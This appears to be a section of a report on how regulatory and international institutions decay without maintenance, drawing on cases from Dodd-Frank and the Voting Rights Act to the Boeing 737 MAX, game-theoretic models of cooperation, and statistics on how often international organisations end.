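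The SEC failed in a different way. From 2004 it supervised the five largest investment banks under a programme they could join or leave as they chose. By the end of September 2008, none of the five was still an independent investment bank. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

### Coffee's cycle and a bank that failed in 2023

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which placed closer controls on large banks, restricted their trading on their own account and created a bureau to protect consumers. The legal scholar John Coffee expected much of this not to last. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) argues that financial rules follow a "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crash makes the public angry enough to overcome the financial industry, and Congress legislates quickly. The public then loses interest,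 while the industry stays engaged and its lobbyists gradually weaken the rules.

Olson's point about small groups with large stakes explains much of this. Coffee adds reasons specific to finance. Hardly anyone except bankers cares about the exact size at which a bank should face stricter rules. Easy credit is also popular with borrowers and with politicians of both parties, so the industry can argue that looser rules will mean more loans. Crises interrupt the pattern because they encourage "political entrepreneurs" to take on the burden of organising scattered investors, according to a summary of Coffee's earlier work in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). Pecora fits that description well.

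The cycle's length varies widely. After the South Sea Company's shares collapsed in 1720, Parliament's ban on forming companies without a charter lasted about a century. The American laws of the 1930s stayed largely unchanged for fifty years. Congress and regulators began to cut back Dodd-Frank within a few years, and regulators never adopted its planned rules on bankers' bonuses. A theory that allows for a retreat after two years or after a hundred is hard to refute. Coffee acknowledges an exception in Europe, where reform came more slowly after 2008 but no comparable retreat had followed by 2018. Coffee's explanation is that no single party or election can swing policy across the whole European Union.

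Loosening a rule is not always a sign of decay. Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, blames the Act's political origins for the high cost of carrying it out, and has argued elsewhere that laws passed in a crisis should expire unless legislators review and renew them. Coffee concedes part of this, and thinks the Act's threshold for its strictest bank supervision, $50 billion in assets, was probably too low. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, which Coffee thought might be too high.

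Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. The bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It had put its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. More than nine-tenths of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. They took out $42 billion in one day and tried to take out another $100 billion the next. The government then guaranteed all the bank's deposits.

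The Federal Reserve's own review listed the bank's managers as the first cause, followed by supervisors who noticed some of the problems but acted too slowly. It also found that looser rules, and pressure from above to supervise more lightly, had hindered the supervisors. This supports Coffee's argument, though stricter rules might not have saved the bank, because the official stress tests of the time mostly modelled recessions in which interest rates fell, and this bank failed because they rose. The events that followed resemble a faster version of the cycle. Regulators proposed much higher capital requirements in July 2023, the banks campaigned against them, and by September 2024 the Federal Reserve was ready to halve the increase for the largest banks.

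### Ninety-five years to enforce an amendment

The Fifteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Southern states found ways around it, including poll taxes and literacy tests that officials applied as they pleased. Louisiana had 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, according to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). The amendment's text did not change in those eight years, but hostile governments attacked the right it protected, and Congress did nothing to defend that right for decades.

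Congress passed civil rights laws in 1957, 1960 and 1964 that let the federal government sue over voting discrimination. The suits were slow, and when a court struck down one voting test, a state could adopt another. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 followed years of organising by civil rights activists, at great personal risk, and police violence against marchers at Selma, Alabama. Under the Act's preclearance rule, a covered state or county could not change any voting procedure until it proved to the Attorney General or a court in Washington that the change would not discriminate. The rule covered places that had used a literacy test or something similar in 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted that year.

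Preclearance was due to expire after five years, but Congress renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, the last two times for 25 years. Congress updated the formula with data from 1968 in the first renewal and from 1972 in the second, and did not change it again. The figures below, which Chief Justice John Roberts quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013), compare voter registration in the six states the Act originally covered in full.

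| State | Black registration, 1965 (%) | White lead, 1965 (points) | Black registration, 2004 (%) | White lead, 2004 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 19.3 | 49.9 | 72.9 | 0.9 |
| Georgia | 27.4 | 35.2 | 64.2 | −0.7 |
| Louisiana | 31.6 | 48.9 | 71.1 | 4.0 |
| Mississippi | 6.7 | 63.2 | 76.1 | −3.8 |
| South Carolina | 37.3 | 38.4 | 71.1 | 3.3 |
| Virginia | 38.3 | 22.8 | 57.4 | 10.8 |

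The Court struck down the formula by a vote of five to four, which left preclearance applying almost nowhere. Roberts accepted that discrimination still existed and that the Act was responsible for much of the progress. However, preclearance treated some states differently from others. He held that Congress could justify this only by present conditions, but the formula relied on data about forty years old.

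Roberts also pointed out that the Attorney General had objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the rule's first decade but only 0.16 percent in the decade before the 2006 renewal. The drop could mean that the states no longer wanted to discriminate, or that they had stopped proposing changes they knew would fail. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg took the second view in dissent. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* quotes her comparison of ending preclearance to discarding an umbrella in a rainstorm "because you are not getting wet". The same dispute can arise over any control that works by deterrence, because a lack of violations could mean either that the control is working or that it is no longer needed.

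Events since 2013 mostly support Ginsburg's argument. The Equal Justice Initiative, which campaigns for civil rights, reports that places newly free of preclearance introduced identification requirements and restricted early voting. The effect on turnout is less certain. Black turnout has fallen relative to white turnout since 2012, but Barack Obama was on the ballot that year, so the ruling is only one possible cause.

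Preclearance fell after Congress chose in 2006 to extend the old formula rather than rewrite it. Congress probably made that choice because any new list of states would have started a fight that might have sunk the renewal. An updated formula would have deprived the Court of its main argument, but the Court had also expressed broader doubts about treating states unequally and might have struck down a newer formula too. Congress has been able to write one ever since the ruling. The House passed a bill to do so in 2021, but it died in the Senate.

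### The Voting Rights Act in 2026

Section 2 of the Act bans racial discrimination in voting throughout the country and has no expiry date, as the Court emphasised when it ended preclearance. In 1980 the Court read the section as covering only deliberate discrimination. Two years later Congress amended it so that discriminatory results were enough to violate it, an example of maintaining a law by revising it. For decades afterwards, minority voters could use Section 2 to challenge electoral maps that split them among districts where they would always lose.

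In April 2026 the Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais* by six to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that challengers must now produce evidence supporting a strong inference that a state drew its map to disadvantage voters because of their race. They must also show that party politics does not explain the map. That is very difficult where most Black voters support one party and most white voters the other, since federal courts allow states to draw districts for partisan advantage. Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, argued that the South had changed greatly since the 1980s and that, without these requirements, litigants could pass off partisan complaints as racial ones. Kagan replied that the Court had restored the intent test that Congress rejected in 1982.

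Some states redrew their maps within weeks to remove districts with non-white majorities. Democrats still won the House in November, so the new maps did not give Republicans the control they had hoped for. According to an election law specialist cited by Schoenherr (2026) in *WashU Expert*, the result softened the immediate political impact of *Callais* but did not reduce its long-term consequences for minority representation. Congress could still respond, for example by requiring independent commissions to draw the districts.

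Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act shows that upkeep does not always preserve a law. Its supporters organised, used it constantly, and revised it when a court weakened it, but it still lost much of its force. The Act's nationwide ban on literacy tests, which Congress made permanent in 1975, still stands and has needed far less attention. A ban on one conspicuous practice is easier to keep than a rule that requires officials or judges to assess every new map, and by 1975 few politicians wanted the tests back.

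### Effort, habit and profit

The phrase "concerted and sustained efforts" fits the Voting Rights Act almost perfectly. It also fits the creation of the SEC, if a campaign of two or three years counts as sustained, and deposit insurance, if small banks count among those making the effort. It is a poor fit for libel law, editing, and peer review before the 1970s.

The separate statement in *Science* that these institutions "required continual revision" fits the whole list better. Even those that began as habits or businesses later needed people to change rules, pay salaries or read a growing number of papers. How a control begins therefore seems a poor guide to how much work it will need later.

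The list is biased, though, because Farrell and colleagues picked institutions that people still recognise. Eight American states set up deposit insurance funds between 1908 and 1917, and all of the funds had collapsed by 1930. Farmers and small bankers had campaigned for those funds too. But the funds covered too few banks, most of them in farming areas, where banks failed together when crop prices fell. More effort by the funds' supporters could not have made up for that.

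## When institutions hold without upkeep, and when they do not

British drivers keep to the left without needing a campaign every year. Most controls on powerful technologies are different because they require someone to give up a gain, and such a rule lasts only while people expect to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. This supports the premise that few of these controls hold by themselves.

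### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

*The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) calls a pattern like driving on the left "customary, expected and self-enforcing", because everyone has good reason to conform as long as everyone else does. The philosopher David Hume gave an older example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising each other anything, because otherwise the boat will not move (*Convention*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

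Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. According to Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004), Quebec and Ontario originally drove on the right while British Columbia drove on the left, and Canada only began moving everyone to the right in the 1920s. Such a change takes organisation, since the first few drivers to switch on their own would crash. Once everyone has switched, keeping the rule takes little more than teaching it to new drivers.

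Young's *Social Norms* (2007) describes two other ways a norm can hold. Others may disapprove of people who break it, as when someone pushes into a queue, or people may absorb it, as when they take their rubbish home even though no one is watching. Both take few resources, but disapproval needs someone willing to object, sometimes at considerable personal sacrifice, and newcomers have to be taught the habit. Bad norms can also last. Where duelling was the proper answer to an insult, anyone who refused to fight lost standing.

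Compatibility standards such as the internet's work like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because each party benefits from following them as long as others do. Safety rules seldom work this way. A firm that skips an expensive test saves money whether or not its rivals run theirs, so it needs some other reason to test.

### When the threat of losing cooperation is enough

Suppose two countries share a fishery and agree to limit their catches. In a season when both keep the limit, each gets a payoff R, for reward. If one overfishes while the other keeps the limit, the one that overfishes gets T, for temptation. If both overfish, each gets P, for punishment. T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and a country that keeps the limit while the other overfishes gets the smallest payoff. In a single season, each country does better by overfishing, no matter what the other does,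 so both overfish and get P when they could have had R. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

But the countries meet again every season, and each can threaten to overfish forever if the other breaches the agreement once. Whether the threat works depends on d, the weight between 0 and 1 that a country gives to next season's payoff compared with this season's. If d is 0.7, a payoff of 10 next season counts as 7 now. A government that expects to lose office or the agreement to end soon has a lower d.

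Keeping the limit for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later season, worth T + dP/(1 − d) in all. Keeping the limit is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Two countries with d = 0.7 will cooperate, because keeping the limit is worth 10 to each and breaking it only about 7.3. Now suppose better sonar lets a cheat take far more fish, so that T rises to 9 while R and P stay the same. The threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. Keeping the limit is still worth 10, but breaking it is now worth about 11.3, so the agreement fails even though its text is unchanged and neither government has become more short-sighted.

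The condition shows only that cooperation can last, since overfishing by both sides every season is also stable, whatever the value of d. Permanent punishment is harsh, because one false alarm would end the agreement for good. Milder punishments allow for mistakes but deter less.

The calculation also assumes that each country sees a breach at once. If overfishing goes unnoticed for one more season, the cheat collects T twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes d² ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Even with the old sonar and T = 5, the threshold for d rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, so countries with d = 0.7 no longer cooperate. Patrol boats and catch audits that exposed a breach within the season would bring the threshold back down. Each country could spend up to 0.8 a season on them, more than a quarter of its payoff from cooperation, before it would gain more by cheating and ending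 those payments. The agreement enforces itself in the sense that it has no outside enforcer, but its members still have to keep paying for monitoring.

### Genoa, Venice and slow erosion

The change that broke the fishery agreement came from outside. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that an institution can also change the conditions it depends on. These conditions, which they call "quasi-parameters", include wealth, military strength and people's loyalties. People treat them as fixed when deciding what to do, but the institution gradually shifts them. An institution reinforces itself if these shifts widen the range of circumstances in which people have reason to keep to it, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

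Medieval Genoa is their main example of an institution that undermined itself. Its leading clans governed the city together from about 1096, and each refrained from seizing power because it feared the others' soldiers. Peace brought trade, which made control of the city more valuable. The clans responded by fortifying their quarters, recruiting followers and teaching their members to avenge insults. From 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, threatened northern Italy, which gave the clans a reason to stay united. When civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war. The city had been at peace without an outside threat before 1154, but by 1164 control of it was worth much more.

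In the fishery's terms, prosperity raised T, the prize for seizing Genoa, but it would also have raised R, the rewards of sharing it. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the threshold. The argument therefore requires either that T grew faster than R or that fighting did not become more expensive as the prize grew. Either is plausible, but growing wealth alone does not make a peace less stable.

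In 1194 the Genoese tried to restore peace by hiring an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and judges. He received his high wage only at the end of a successful term. A clan that had taken over the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he could credibly threaten to side against any clan that tried. This worked for a while, but it did not end the rivalry between the clans. They continued to arm and recruit, and eventually no podestà could hold the balance between them.

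Venice's clans had also fought for centuries over the office of Doge. Late in the eleventh century they set up a system that spread the gains from trade among all of them, and each expected the others to use force against anyone who attacked it. As trade grew, every clan had more to lose from a coup, and loyalty to the clans seems to have weakened.

Two cities are not much evidence, and these two differed from the start. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice's clans were more equal in strength and that the city had a run of able leaders. The conditions that mattered are also easier to identify once the outcome is known. But the theory does explain why a failing institution can look healthy. People rarely see all the conditions that support a rule or have time to keep reconsidering it. Even when they notice a change, they can't be sure others will switch to the same new behaviour, so they continue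 as before until a crisis shows that the old behaviour no longer benefits them.

An institution can reinforce itself without giving better value. Greif and Laitin point out that public pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children to support them in old age. With more pensioners and fewer workers, the scheme pays out less for each contribution but gains voters who will defend it.

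### Reasons to expect durability

Many scholars of international politics think institutions are more durable than this. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane explained why trade and monetary arrangements led by the United States after the Second World War outlasted its dominance. Such arrangements are hard to set up because governments must bargain at length without knowing who will keep their word. Once an arrangement exists, officials meet regularly, learn what their counterparts intend and can take on a new subject with little extra effort. Even a government that dislikes some of the rules may prefer keeping them to starting again. Keohane concludes that these arrangements are "easier to maintain than to construct" and tend to "evolve rather than to die".

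Keohane also describes how an arrangement that covers many subjects discourages cheating on any one of them. A government may want to protect its makers of nuts and bolts with an import quota, but if it breaks the trade rules, its partners may be slower to open their markets to its semiconductors. Each decision about whether to cheat becomes part of a repeated game, in which cheating can damage a government's reputation.

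*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) gives several more reasons from the same literature why institutions might last. An institution can bring increasing returns, because members get better at using it and each gains more as others adopt the same rules. People who have invested on the assumption that the rules will last resist changing them. Officials may come to take the rules for granted and hardly think of breaking them. Staff who have finished their task tend to find a new one rather than close the organisation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni doubts that these forces are as strong as the theories imply, having found that 39 percent of the intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015.

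Most of these are reasons for people to keep paying for an institution, not reasons to think it would last if they stopped. Keohane's well-informed officials draw salaries, and someone has to organise the meetings where they learn each other's intentions. Keohane says that international arrangements are "not self-executing". By the early 1980s, governments had used the retaliation clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, only once, and without effect. Olson's problem explains why, since the state that punishes a cheat bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Reputation works better because a bad one harms only the offender, but it works only while governments watch one another and remember what they saw.

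The argument about staff is an even weaker reason to expect a control to last. Boiler inspectors who switched from inspecting to running conferences would keep their jobs without making boilers any safer.

Habit is the best candidate for something that works without upkeep, since an engineer who would be ashamed to falsify a test needs no inspector. But a profession still has to train its recruits, and an honest engineer may lose contracts to a rival who cuts corners. Habit may also hide a failure for years, as it did in the imaginary town that stopped replacing its inspectors.

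An institution that needs little upkeep still needs some, but the amount affects how likely it is to last. A treaty that needs three officials and an annual meeting, and that every member wants to keep, is in little danger, while one that needs thousands of inspectors, whose salaries a finance ministry would like to save, is in much more. If Keohane is right that an arrangement takes less effort to maintain once it exists, the premise that few controls hold by themselves can be true even if most controls are not fragile.

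### What upkeep consists of

Lawrence and Suddaby define maintenance as "supporting, repairing or recreating the social mechanisms that ensure compliance" (quoted in Dansou and Langley, 2012, *Institutional Work and the Notion of Test*). Of the 18 kinds of institutional work they identify, six maintain institutions, nine create them and three disrupt them. *Institutional Work* (Gidley and Palmer, 2021) reviewed 452 later articles and found that maintenance, once little studied, had become the most common of the three subjects in the articles' titles. It also reported complaints that the concept is poorly defined. Much of this research consists of case studies and interviews, often with people who do maintenance work. It is good evidence of what upkeep involves, but it can't show how often institutions do well without upkeep.

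For the fishery, upkeep has five parts:

- Money pays for patrol boats, audits and the staff who run them.
- Skill lets inspectors spot a false catch record and biologists estimate how many fish are left.
- Enforcement makes cheating cost more than it brings in, through fines, lost licences or the other country's retaliation.
- Revision changes the rules when circumstances change, for example by limiting sonar or lowering the quota.
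- Legitimacy, the belief that the rules are fair and worth having, leads crews to obey when no one is near and to report those who don't.

A surplus of one part does not necessarily make up for a lack of another. More patrol boats will not help a fishery if its quota is based on fish stocks from twenty years ago, and even a perfect quota achieves nothing if courts never fine anyone for exceeding it. Opponents can also choose which part to attack. *Overcoming institutionalised barriers to digital health systems* summarises Lawrence and Suddaby's three ways of disrupting an institution: getting the state, often through its courts, to remove the penalties and rewards behind a rule; attacking the rule's moral basis; and undermining the beliefs people take for granted. None of these requires cutting the budget, so spending alone is a poor measure of upkeep.

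Upkeep is also easy to overlook. *Maintaining Places of Social Inclusion*, a study of a hospital emergency department and Ebola, describes much of it as "nearly invisible and often mundane". Staff follow procedures, fill in forms and train newcomers, and an official looking for savings may see little result from this work.

Revision is perhaps the easiest part of upkeep to put off, because the daily work can continue without it. *Institutional work to maintain, repair, and improve the regulatory regime* (van Oijen, Wallenburg and colleagues, 2020) describes how duties in the supervision of Dutch clinical trials stayed unclear for years. A 1999 law gave overlapping roles to the health inspectorate and a central research committee, while local ethics committees approved most trials. In 2003 the inspectorate began to inspect the committees, and the bodies disagreed about who supervised whom.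 An official review criticised the division of tasks in 2004. The health ministry redefined it in 2005, but the country's changes to fit new European rules fragmented the system further.

The Propatria trial, which tested probiotics on patients with acute pancreatitis in fifteen hospitals, then drew wide press coverage in 2008. Twenty-four patients who received the probiotics died, compared with nine who received a placebo, and only two of the 33 deaths were reported immediately. Investigators also found serious flaws in the trial's design, so clearer supervision might not have saved the patients. But new laws and inspection methods came only after the scandal, four years after the review had identified the problem. In 2012, another review found it was still unclear who was responsible for handling serious harm to patients during a trial.

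### A test for any arrangement

To judge how far an arrangement holds by itself, imagine that everyone who is paid to maintain it stops work tomorrow. Then ask:

1. Would someone who broke the rule alone be better off? If not, the arrangement is like driving on the left, and people mainly need to know the rule.
2. If they would gain, how soon would the others notice? A breach that anyone can see needs no inspectors, but one that only an audit can uncover does.
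3. Would those who noticed have reason to respond, even at some cost to themselves? If each would leave it to the others, the threat is empty.
4. Is the gain from cheating growing, because of new technology or because of the arrangement's own success? If so, the rule will need revising even if everyone obeys it today.

The same arrangement may sustain one kind of behaviour without upkeep but not another. An American utility that left INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, would find it very hard to insure its reactor, and the insurers would notice at once, so membership nearly holds by itself. A utility that stayed a member but postponed repairs would save money, and outsiders might not find out for years. INPO therefore needs its inspectors much more to keep the reactors safe than to keep its members.

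## How institutions decay, and how often

Evidence on both how institutions lose their effect and how often they close helps test whether controls decay without upkeep.

### The forms of decay

In a 2004 article on American social policy, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described "drift", in which rules stay the same while the world around them changes. Opponents of the welfare state had repealed few of its main programmes, but work and family life had changed, and the programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Hacker pointed out that drift can suit a programme's opponents, because blocking an update is easier than winning a repeal. Drift also occurred when overnight lending grew up outside deposit insurance, and when Congress kept a voting formula based on data from 1972. In 2005, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen listed drift among five kinds of gradual change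 and concluded that institutions need active maintenance just to stay as they are. Their conclusion is close to the premise of this report, but they based it on case studies, which can't show how often neglected institutions fail.

An institution is captured when it comes to serve those it should restrain, though Stigler thought most regulation served them from the start. For example, an inspector might ignore breaches of an up-to-date standard in the hope of a job with the manufacturer. Capture differs from drift, in which an inspector might faithfully apply a standard from the 1970s to a machine from the 2020s. An industry that lobbies to keep an outdated rule can cause both at once.

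Decay is usually easier to see when an institution loses money. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *From reform to reinvention* (April 2026), the United States owed the United Nations billions of dollars in dues, and the Secretary-General had warned of a severe cash crisis. The UN's reserves could have run out by the middle of the year, even though its Charter had not changed.

An institution can lose knowledge even while its budget holds up. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, quotes a 2012 report on the secretariat of CARICOM, a trade organisation of Caribbean countries. The secretariat had once attracted the region's best people, but by 2012 many of its senior staff were past retirement age, and young recruits tended to leave once the job had boosted their CVs. The report partly blamed the secretariat's location in Georgetown, Guyana, which had been fairly prosperous when CARICOM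 began but had since become poor and violent. Reorganisation can also scatter expertise, and there were worries that this would happen when the US arms control agency became part of the State Department in 1999.

Members can also leave. Japan's exit from the International Whaling Commission in 2019 is one of the cases in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024). The commission survived, but its ban on commercial whaling no longer bound Japan.

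Any of these losses can produce a zombie organisation, which makes little progress on its mandate but still exists and may still meet, so someone who checks only whether it exists will miss the problem.

### Which form was the Boeing 737 MAX?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had approved the model in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* attributes the crashes partly to "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". But there is also evidence of drift and lost knowledge.

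The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle at which it meets the air. In Indonesia, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air plane. On the next flight, later that day, the sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots struggled against the software until a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening. The plane crashed the following day, 13 minutes after take-off.

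Good Morning America reports that Congress had mandated a programme under which manufacturers such as Boeing do some of the certification work on their own aircraft, so the FAA did not check the whole 737 MAX design itself. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since the people checking the design worked for the company that wanted it approved. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over the structure of FAA oversight among the five main factors in the committee's report. Both suggest regulatory capture, although only the committee's Democratic staff produced the report.

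The committee also found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, and Good Morning America reports that this was partly to avoid closer FAA scrutiny. This fits less well with capture, because a company has little reason to hide a system from a regulator that will approve anything. Boeing apparently still expected some FAA staff to do their jobs. Capture may have gone further among senior officials than among engineers, in which case the term describes only part of the agency.

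The case for drift rests on the age of the aircraft's design. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the agency approved it by amending the existing certificate. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair. But Congress had chosen to delegate certification work, so drift does not explain the delegation. The head of the FAA, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve. American aviation had also become much safer over the previous two decades, so delegation had long been compatible with a good safety record.

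Loss of knowledge is probably the main cause of decay. When a manufacturer does the checking, the regulator's engineers have fewer chances to learn how a new design works, and they depend on the company to tell them which parts deserve attention. This can work well while the company is candid, but when it isn't, the regulator may not know enough to notice. Relying on the company's judgement also makes the regulator easier to capture.

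Each form of decay needs a different remedy. Drift requires new rules on derivative aircraft, capture requires more independence for the people who do the checking, and lost knowledge requires more engineers at the FAA. Congress tried some of each in a law it passed in December 2020, after both crashes.

### How often international organisations end

Intergovernmental organisations are fairly easy to count, because states usually create them by treaty and give them a secretariat, a budget and regular meetings. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 of 561 such organisations, or 39 percent, had ended by 2015. The 218 include bodies that had been inactive for more than ten years, even if nobody had formally closed them.

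Not all of these endings were failures, since 61 of the 218 organisations had a legal successor and another 40 merged with or joined another organisation. The remaining 117, about a fifth of the original 561, ended outright, mostly because members dissolved them or let them fall into disuse. The average lifespan of those that ended was 23 years, but this understates how long such organisations last because it excludes those still operating. The risk of ending was highest in the first three decades, and 11 of the 24 organisations founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015.

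The risk that a body would end varied with its purpose. In a statistical model that controlled for region, membership and scope, technical and scientific bodies were about 40 percent less likely than economic ones to end in any given year. Security bodies were about 80 percent more likely than economic ones to end when the model counted mergers and successions as survival, but the difference was not statistically significant when it counted them as deaths.

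The First World War shows a similar pattern, though the numbers are much smaller. The war ended only two of the 19 technical bodies that existed in 1914, but six of the ten economic bodies and both security bodies. The survivors included the predecessors of today's telecommunication and postal unions. A country that ignored their standards would mainly have made its own telegrams and letters harder to deliver, so members had good reason to follow them, just as drivers have good reason to keep left where everyone else does. An agreement to limit weapons requires governments to give up something they may want, so it is probably more like the security bodies.

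Routine upkeep would not have saved some of these organisations, because a war can destroy even a well-funded one. About 29 percent of existing organisations ended during the 1940s, compared with 5 percent during the 1980s. In a later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identified outside shocks as a leading immediate cause, and found that new organisations, those with few members and those without a central structure were the most vulnerable.

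*The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) uses a similar list but does not count an organization as dead if another legally replaced or absorbed it. It classes an organization as major if it had a large membership, strong powers or at least 50 staff.

| Group | Organisations | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 534 | 140 | 26% |
| Minor | 381 | 124 | 33% |
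| Major | 153 | 16 | 10% |
| At least 50 staff | 126 | 6 | 5% |
| At least 300 staff | 49 | 1 | 2% |

Checking individual cases raised the number of dead major bodies from 16 to 21, which would put the share nearer 14 percent. The additions included the League of Nations.

The staff figures are these studies' closest measure of upkeep, and they fit the premise. But they can't show that having more staff helped organisations survive, because governments may hire more people for bodies they already value. The figures also come from the last year each body reported them, so an organisation that lost most of its staff before closing would be recorded as small. A better test would compare organisations that lost money for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a budget dispute in one member's parliament, with similar ones that kept their funding.

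Member withdrawals do not reliably predict whether an organisation will end. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014 and found that only 7 percent of organisational deaths followed any withdrawal. In about 40 percent of withdrawals, the state later rejoined. When a founding member left, however, the risk of death in the following year was roughly five times as high. Withdrawal by an economically powerful state appeared to help organisations survive, perhaps because it prompted reforms or removed an obstructive member. But that estimate is so extreme that it probably reflects an absence of deaths in the year after such exits more than a large protective effect.

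These results are about whether an organisation continues to exist, so the whaling commission counts as a survivor even without Japan.

### Organisations that survive without doing much

Debre (2022), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, distinguishes decline, a gradual loss of strength, numbers, quality or value, from death. Gray (2018) tried to measure something similar by classifying 70 international economic organisations year by year from 1948 to 2013. The study's percentages are therefore shares of these yearly classifications, not of the organisations' final outcomes.

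Gray classed about 52 percent of the organisations as alive, 38 percent as zombies and 10 percent as dead. An organisation counted as dead in any year when the standard yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive. It counted as alive if it had met that year and its members traded with one another at least as much as Gray estimated they would, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. It counted as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than that.

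The test is crude, as Gray partly acknowledges. Members may trade heavily because of another agreement, or trade little because of a war that no secretariat could have prevented. A measure based on trade also misses an organisation's success at something new. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade for fifteen years, then moved into security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

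Even deciding whether an organisation is alive can be difficult. Gray classified the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, as alive in 2013, after it held its first full meeting in eighteen years. Dijkstra and Debre listed it as dead, saying it had not met since 2007.

Gray also found that organisations were more likely to be alive when their staff could act independently and when their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for hardship postings. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of an organisation's staff, but it supports the idea that institutions depend on skilled people as well as money.

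### Constitutions and federal agencies

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts the typical lifespan of national constitutions written since 1789 at about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer when they were easier to amend, more detailed and more inclusive of the country's main groups. Easier amendment may help a constitution last by allowing it to be updated, but the link may also reflect calmer politics, because a country where rival parties can agree on an amendment is less likely to have a coup. Replacing a constitution does not necessarily end a country's other institutions, since courts, property law and much of the civil service may carry on under the new one. A government can also ignore a constitution that remains in force on paper.

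American government agencies look much sturdier. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman followed 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed fifty years later, a loss of about 0.3 percent a year. But David Lewis later found that 62 percent of the agencies the government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. Kaufman's sample included only agencies that had already survived until 1923, while Lewis followed agencies from their first year. The risk to international organisations also falls with age.

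Kaufman's finding is the best statistical evidence that public organisations are hard to abolish. It is weaker evidence that they can survive without maintenance, because Congress kept funding the agencies he studied and they kept hiring.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows why repair can matter more than durability. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real institution.

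Suppose an institution has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and nobody repairs it if it fails. Its chance of lasting a century is about 37 percent (0.99^100). If keeping a technology in check requires three such institutions to all work, and they fail independently, the chance that all three last the century is about 5 percent. If any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one lasts is about 75 percent.

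In practice, institutions often fail together, as many did in the 1940s. If the three bodies always survive or fail together, the chance is 37 percent in both cases. Backups are therefore less useful than they seem if the same war or budget crisis would remove them all.

The 1 percent is a round number, but it is close to the actual rate for international organisations, which ended at a rate of about 0.7 percent a year in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data. If that rate stayed constant, about half of them would last a century. But organisations may stop being effective long before they end.

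Suppose a less reliable body works for 20 years on average before it fails, and people then take two years to restore it. It works for 20 years out of every 22, or 91 percent of the time. If they can restore it in six months, it works 98 percent of the time. The body with a 1 percent yearly risk and no repair would work for only about 63 percent of a century on average. So a body that fails five times as often can still provide much more protection if people repair it.

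Repair time includes the time needed to notice the failure. An empty bank account is obvious within weeks, but drift and capture may take years to detect, so the two-year repair time in the example could be too short. Averages also don't show when failures happen. An institution that works 98 percent of the time still provides no protection for about two years in a century. That might be tolerable for a body that sets accounting standards, but much less so for one that guards material for nuclear weapons.

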